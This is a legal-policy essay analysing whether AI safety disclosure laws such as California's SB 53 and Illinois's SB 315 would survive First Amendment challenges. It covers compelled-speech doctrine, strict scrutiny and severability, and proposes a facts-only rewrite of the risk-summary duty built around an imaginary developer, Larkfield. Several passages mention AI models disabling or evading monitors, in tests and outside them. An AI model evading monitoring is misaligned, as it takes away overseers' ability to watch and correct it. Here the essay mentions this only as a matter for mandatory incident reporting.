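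A company would have its best chance challenging the SB 53 category for models that deceive their developers, because that category depends on a judgment about increased risk. A legislature could remove that judgment by requiring developers to report every time a model disables or evades a monitor outside a test, and letting officials decide what each incident means. This would produce many trivial reports, since a model can interfere with a monitoring tool by accident while doing ordinary work.

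A duty to publish test methods and results would probably face intermediate scrutiny, as the emissions figures did. The state would argue that scores are facts about the company's own product, and that hardly anyone else can obtain them before release. The company would answer that choosing the tests takes judgment and that raw scores can mislead. If testers switch off a model's safeguards to see the worst it can do, customers learn little from the score about the version they can buy. The company could also point out that the last glyphosate warning failed because of its overall message.

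The state can reduce that problem by requiring the company to also publish the test conditions and letting it add an explanation. The state could probably also prescribe a standard method. SB 253 requires companies to calculate emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, an accounting standard written by outside organizations, and the Ninth Circuit still treated the figures for a company's own operations as facts. The state would need to allow some redaction, because a detailed description of a biology test could help an attacker.

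An existing safety framework is a policy the company wrote for itself. In June the law firm Akerman took a favorable view of Illinois's SB 315, calling its disclosures "descriptions of internal processes and external events, not ideological positions". It added that no one appears to dispute the importance of having a policy on catastrophic risks. That slightly overstates the agreement, since some researchers think the risks are imaginary. But the bill passed the Illinois House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a judge would find it hard to call the subject as divisive as hate speech.

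The company's best answer is that the frontier safety laws require more than publishing an existing document. They make a developer that has no framework write one, on topics the state chose. A law that makes a company publish whatever framework it has is therefore more likely to survive a challenge than California's SB 53. SB 53's requirement to justify every material change is even less likely to survive, because it makes the company present an argument.

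### Thresholds and risk summaries

If the threshold is a number, like the limit of 25 tasks that the imaginary developer Larkfield set itself, the state would compare the result to an emissions figure. Larkfield would reply that announcing "our model is above our danger threshold" is a confession, like the conflict-minerals statement. Larkfield has the better argument when the threshold is a phrase that needs interpretation. A win for the state could backfire by giving companies a reason to replace their numbers with phrases.

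The risk summaries that SB 53 already requires have perhaps a one-in-three chance of surviving a challenge in the Ninth Circuit. A company would argue that the climate ruling decides the case, because a summary of catastrophic risk combines a prediction with a judgment about how much danger is acceptable. The state's best reply is that the developer is describing its own product, in its own words, as it puts that product on the market. Judges could accept this reply without contradicting the climate ruling, so confidence in this forecast is low.

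Akerman's optimism carries less weight here. The firm wrote five months before the climate ruling, and its First Amendment analysis covers frameworks, audit results and incident reports but not the risk summaries, the part of the law most exposed to challenge. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, had already complained that the Illinois bill would make private parties reach "highly subjective determinations", and a challenger would make the same argument in court.

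New York's risk summary requirement might survive even if California's did not, because the Second Circuit has so far objected to a state's definitions only where they concerned other people's speech. If the two courts disagreed about nearly identical statutes, the Supreme Court would have a good reason to take the case.

### Warnings, probabilities and beliefs

A state-written warning would probably face a more lenient test than the risk summary but be less likely to survive a challenge. A court would likely treat a warning on a product page as commercial speech because it appears close to a sale. But a sentence such as "this model could contribute to a catastrophe" would fail Zauderer review because it is controversial, and would then probably fail intermediate scrutiny, as the glyphosate warning did.

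The state's best argument is that everyone recognizes an official warning as the government's message. This works well when nobody disputes the content, as in William Jay's example on the a16z podcast of telling people how long they have been using an AI service. It helps much less when the content is disputed, as it was with glyphosate.

If a law required AI companies to publish a probability of catastrophe, readers could compare the numbers. Verbal descriptions are harder to compare, because "low but real" might mean one in a hundred to one company and one in a million to another. But a company would object that the law makes it invent an opinion and present it as a measurement. A narrower law could require a company to publish an estimate only if it had already calculated one and used it in deciding to release a model. That law would have a better chance in court, but companies would probably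 stop calculating these estimates to avoid having to publish them.

Executives who are asked to disclose their personal beliefs about AI risk don't lose the protection against compelled speech that *Barnette* gave schoolchildren just because they run a company. The state could argue that the public deserves to know what the people building these systems expect to happen, but the same argument could be made for disclosing their politics or religion.

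### Could the state satisfy strict scrutiny?

If a court applies strict scrutiny to the risk summaries, California should have little trouble showing a compelling interest. Akerman counts preventing mass casualties and the spread of weapons of mass destruction among a state's most important obligations, and a judge is unlikely to disagree. The state would find it much harder to prove that it needs to compel this particular speech.

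*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) shows how much evidence the Supreme Court can demand. California had banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors and required an "18" label on the packages. The Court struck down the law 7–2. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for a five-justice majority that the state had to identify an "actual problem" and show that restricting speech was "actually necessary to the solution".

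California relied mainly on studies by the psychologist Craig Anderson and others. The studies found a correlation between playing violent games and small effects, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes afterwards. They didn't show that the games caused minors to act aggressively, and Anderson had testified that the effects were about the same as those of violence on television. The state conceded that it couldn't prove a direct causal link, but argued that legislators could make a prediction from competing studies. Scalia replied that the state bears the risk of uncertainty under strict scrutiny, so "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

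California would have better evidence that AI is dangerous than it had for video games. Developers have tested their models for dangerous abilities, and Anthropic has told investors that its best models could give meaningful help to people seeking chemical or biological weapons. A judge would have trouble dismissing a danger that the industry describes. But no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind SB 53 defines, so the state would be asking the court to accept a prediction.

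The evidence that publishing risk summaries would prevent a disaster is much weaker. California could argue that outside experts would read a summary, notice something the company overlooked, and press it to fix the problem before anyone exploits it. That is a plausible mechanism, but a plausible mechanism is roughly what California had in *Brown*. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule on suppliers' emissions failed in the climate case partly because the state hadn't shown that disclosure was *necessary* to reduce emissions. To do better, California would need examples of published assessments that led to a fix, and reasons why a private report to officials wouldn't have had the same result.

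Scalia's reasoning about voluntary ratings would also hurt the state. The video game industry already had a voluntary rating system that worked fairly well, and he thought that filling the "modest gap" it left could hardly be a compelling interest. AI developers were likewise publishing safety frameworks before SB 53, as the California Legislature acknowledged in the bill. The state would answer that those frameworks were inconsistent and that a company could stop publishing whenever its results became embarrassing.

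Scalia also doubted the state's motives because the law ignored other sources of the same harm, such as violent cartoons. SB 53 is open to a similar objection because it requires risk summaries only from developers with revenue above $500 million, although a smaller company could train an equally dangerous model. *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), one of the few speech cases in which a law has survived strict scrutiny, weakens this objection. The Supreme Court held that a state needn't deal with every part of a problem at once, and it accepted that some interests are hard to prove with documents. But the interest in that case was public confidence in judges who ask for campaign money, and the vote was 5–4.

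### Does a larger danger require less proof?

Defenders of AI disclosure might argue that the *Brown* standard makes no sense for catastrophes. Some children may behave worse while a state waits for proof about video games, but a state that waits for proof that an AI model can help cause a pandemic may not get it until the model has helped cause one.

The Supreme Court came close to adopting this reasoning as a formula in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), which upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders. The lead opinion borrowed a test from Judge Learned Hand, under which a court asks whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability," justifies the limit on speech. Under this test, a small chance of a huge disaster can justify as much restriction as a large chance of a smaller one. For example, a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that would kill a million people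 amounts to 100 expected deaths, as does a 1-in-10 chance of one that would kill a thousand.

The calculation leaves out the effect of the law. If publishing risk summaries cuts the chance of that disaster by 1%, the benefit is one expected death avoided. But if nobody knows whether publication cuts the chance at all, multiplying by a million doesn't help, because the effect could be zero, or even negative if the summaries showed attackers which model would be most useful to them. The size of the harm is a good reason to accept weaker evidence that the danger is real, but not that the disclosure would work, and Scalia required evidence of both.

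*Dennis* is also a precedent that few lawyers would want to rely on. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Court gave much stronger protection to people who advocate crime, allowing the government to punish them only if they intend to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed.

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) would help the state more. The Court upheld a federal ban on giving terrorist organizations "material support", as applied to people who wanted to teach such groups to resolve disputes peacefully. It accepted that the government often has to act on informed judgment instead of concrete evidence when it tries to prevent future attacks. But the Court was deferring to Congress and the executive branch on national security and foreign affairs, where a state has much less claim to deference. A federal disclosure law would therefore be easier to defend than SB 53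 on this point.

The possibility of human extinction also can't excuse the state from proving its case for every risk SB 53 covers, because the law includes much smaller disasters. Those would be terrible too, but governments regularly regulate products that could cause harm on that scale, and they usually have to produce evidence. The argument from extinction also has no obvious stopping point. If a large enough danger justified compelling any speech that might conceivably help, it would justify making executives publish their private fears.

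A judge who accepted the argument might still rule against the state on narrow tailoring. The worse the danger, the stranger it seems to require a summary when the state could require safeguards.

### Facial challenges after *Moody*

Even a company with a strong free-speech argument has to decide how much of a statute to attack. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms moderate posts and required them to explain their decisions to users. NetChoice challenged both laws as invalid in general, but the lower courts mostly considered how they would apply to services like Facebook's news feed and YouTube's homepage. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because nobody had examined the laws' effect on other services, such as direct messages or payment apps. It told the lower courts to ask, for each kind of service covered, whether the required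 explanations unduly burdened expression.

The Ninth Circuit has applied this strictly. In his 2026 opinion on the child-safety law, Smith repeated *Moody*'s point that choosing a facial challenge "comes at a cost". The challenger has to build a record of what the law covers, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett had warned that for some laws this might be "daunting, if not impossible". Smith added that NetChoice, which had given as-applied claims one sentence in its motion, could have brought such a claim on behalf of some of its members.

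SB 53 would be easier to challenge on its face than the social media laws were. Akerman estimates that its revenue threshold of $500 million and its computing threshold together cover perhaps a dozen companies, so a challenger could describe how the law applies to nearly all of them. A challenge to the risk summaries alone would still be stronger than one to the whole Act, because the Act's other duties are more varied. Some of the framework's ten topics call for plain description and others for judgment, and the basic transparency report is almost entirely factual.

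A single developer could also seek protection only for itself. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit granted that kind of relief to members of the trade group NetChoice, which had challenged a California law on addictive social media. One rule required minors' accounts to hide, by default, the number of likes and other feedback on posts. The court held the rule unconstitutional as applied to NetChoice's members because it wasn't the least restrictive way to protect children. But the court also held that NetChoice lacked standing to challenge the law's limits on personalized feeds on its members' behalf. An AI trade group might face the same problem if its members' models and safety policies differed too much. The risk-summary duty covers only about a dozen companies, though, so a few individual victories would leave little of it to enforce.

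### How much of a statute could remain?

If a company successfully challenged one disclosure duty, the court would have to decide whether the others could stand. California courts ask whether removing the invalid part leaves the text grammatical, whether the rest works by itself, and whether the legislature would have passed the rest alone. A severability clause mostly helps with the last question.

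An apparently minor provision put the rest of the child-safety law at risk. It gave businesses that met certain conditions 90 days to correct a violation before the state could sue. The Ninth Circuit blocked that grace period in 2024 because its wording depended on the invalid risk assessment. The trial judge then concluded that the legislature wouldn't have wanted any of the law without the grace period. In 2026 Smith's panel reversed her because NetChoice hadn't shown that her conclusion was likely to be right.

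A court could more easily uphold part of SB 53, because the law lists the risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps under the framework as separate items in the transparency report. A judge could strike the requirement to disclose the assessments and keep the one covering evaluators. The "results" are harder to separate because the word covers both test scores and conclusions. A federal judge generally can't rewrite a state law to keep one and drop the other, so the public could lose access to the scores as well as the conclusions.

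A ruling against the definition of catastrophic risk would weaken the law far more than a ruling against any one duty, because the framework, the summaries and two of the four kinds of incident all depend on that definition. Akerman points out that several terms in the definition, including "expert-level assistance" and "evading the control", are themselves undefined. The firm thinks a vagueness challenge would probably fail, because courts are more forgiving of civil regulations than of criminal laws.

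A disclosure can also become useless or false when something it refers to no longer exists. The Ninth Circuit struck down the "18" label on video games in 2009 partly because, once the ban on sales to minors was invalid, the label would arguably have given shoppers false information.

### Advice for legislators

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments and to avoid the government's framing of contested issues. They also recommend starting with the problem legislators want to solve, working out what information would help, and connecting each disclosure to an AI product and the people choosing it. They warn that a badly designed law may lose in court and set a precedent that makes better laws harder to defend.

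Colorado's experience supports the advice about contested issues. Its 2024 AI law defined "algorithmic discrimination" in a way that treated some unequal treatment as wrongful but exempted efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. xAI called this a "politicized definition" in its lawsuit. According to Akerman, Colorado then repealed the law before it took effect and replaced it with a narrower one, although political pressure might have produced the same result without the lawsuit. The frontier safety laws define catastrophic risk without taking a comparable position on a social dispute.

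The advice about products is harder to follow, because legislators pass frontier safety laws mainly to protect people who aren't customers. A legislature can still describe who would use the information to make commercial decisions. For example, a hospital deciding whether to give a model access to patient records would want to know if the model had evaded monitoring in tests.

The case law also suggests that legislators should hold hearings on whether people use the disclosures, because judges have asked for that evidence and rarely found it. It suggests putting records and judgments in separate subsections. It also suggests letting companies add their own explanations, which weakens the complaint that a required statement misleads.

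### Rewriting the risk-summary duty

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from a new model and of their results. A version that asked only for facts might read:

> Before it deploys a new frontier model, a large frontier developer must publish the following for each test it has run of the model's ability to help with or carry out an act listed in this section: (1) a description of the test, its date and who ran it; (2) the model's score, and the score of the developer's previous model on the same test; (3) the safeguards active during the test; (4) any numerical limit on the score that the developer set before the test; and (5) any change the developer made to the model or its safeguards because of the test. A developer that has run no such test must state that fact. A developer may redact details that would help someone cause harm,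 and may add any explanation it chooses.

Under the current law, Larkfield might publish its safety team's conclusion that "with its safeguards, the model poses a low but real risk of helping a novice cause mass casualties". Under the rewritten clause, it would report that two outside biologists tested the model in March with its safeguards off. The model completed 31 of 50 tasks, above the limit of 25 and the previous model's 18. Larkfield then added a filter, and when the biologists repeated the test, the model completed 9 tasks.

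The public gains information that it can check and compare. A rise from 18 tasks to 31 would be hard to hide, whereas every company could report "low but real" risk for years without anyone learning whether models were becoming more dangerous. Misstatements would also be easier to prove. SB 53 excuses a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, which protects an opinion much more than a wrong score. The clause would probably face intermediate scrutiny, with the emissions ruling as a favorable precedent.

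The public loses the interpretation, which most readers need. Few people know whether completing 31 laboratory-planning tasks would bring a novice close to making a weapon. The answer depends on what the tests leave out, such as how hard it is to obtain materials and how easily users can get around the filter. Larkfield's safety team would have considered these factors. Some dangers also have no good test. Many small observations, none of which produces a score, may lead a company to worry about losing control of its models.

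Companies could exploit the clause too. A developer could run only easy tests, or stop running the ones that produce alarming numbers. The state could limit this by separately requiring certain tests, since that regulates the company's conduct more than its speech. It would then need officials able to update the tests as models improved.

### The conclusion a company could withhold

The most serious objection to a facts-only law is that a company could leave out the most important thing it knows. Suppose Larkfield's safety team read the test results and advised against releasing the model, but the executives released it anyway. Larkfield could publish every score accurately and never mention the advice. Readers might even find the long list of tests reassuring. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, legal fellow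 Stephany Kim argues that AI companies "shouldn't also be the ones deciding what the public gets to know". She was writing about training data, but her point applies with more force to withheld safety advice.

SB 53 already bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so Larkfield could violate it by telling the public that its model was safe while its own team believed otherwise. Publishing only selected scores might also count as misleading. But the ban does little against a company that publishes all of its scores and offers no opinion. The state could require Larkfield to send the team's conclusion to officials privately, but that would not inform the public.

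A legislature could go further and require a yes-or-no answer to a factual question, such as whether anyone responsible for safety had advised in writing against the release. The answer would record an event inside the company, and Larkfield wouldn't have to explain the advice or agree with it. Larkfield would object that a "yes" effectively reveals an opinion about danger, and the Ninth Circuit might agree, so the requirement probably has no better than an even chance of surviving a challenge. A state that tried this anyway should put the question in its own subsection, so that a court could strike it down without also striking down the requirement to disclose test scores.
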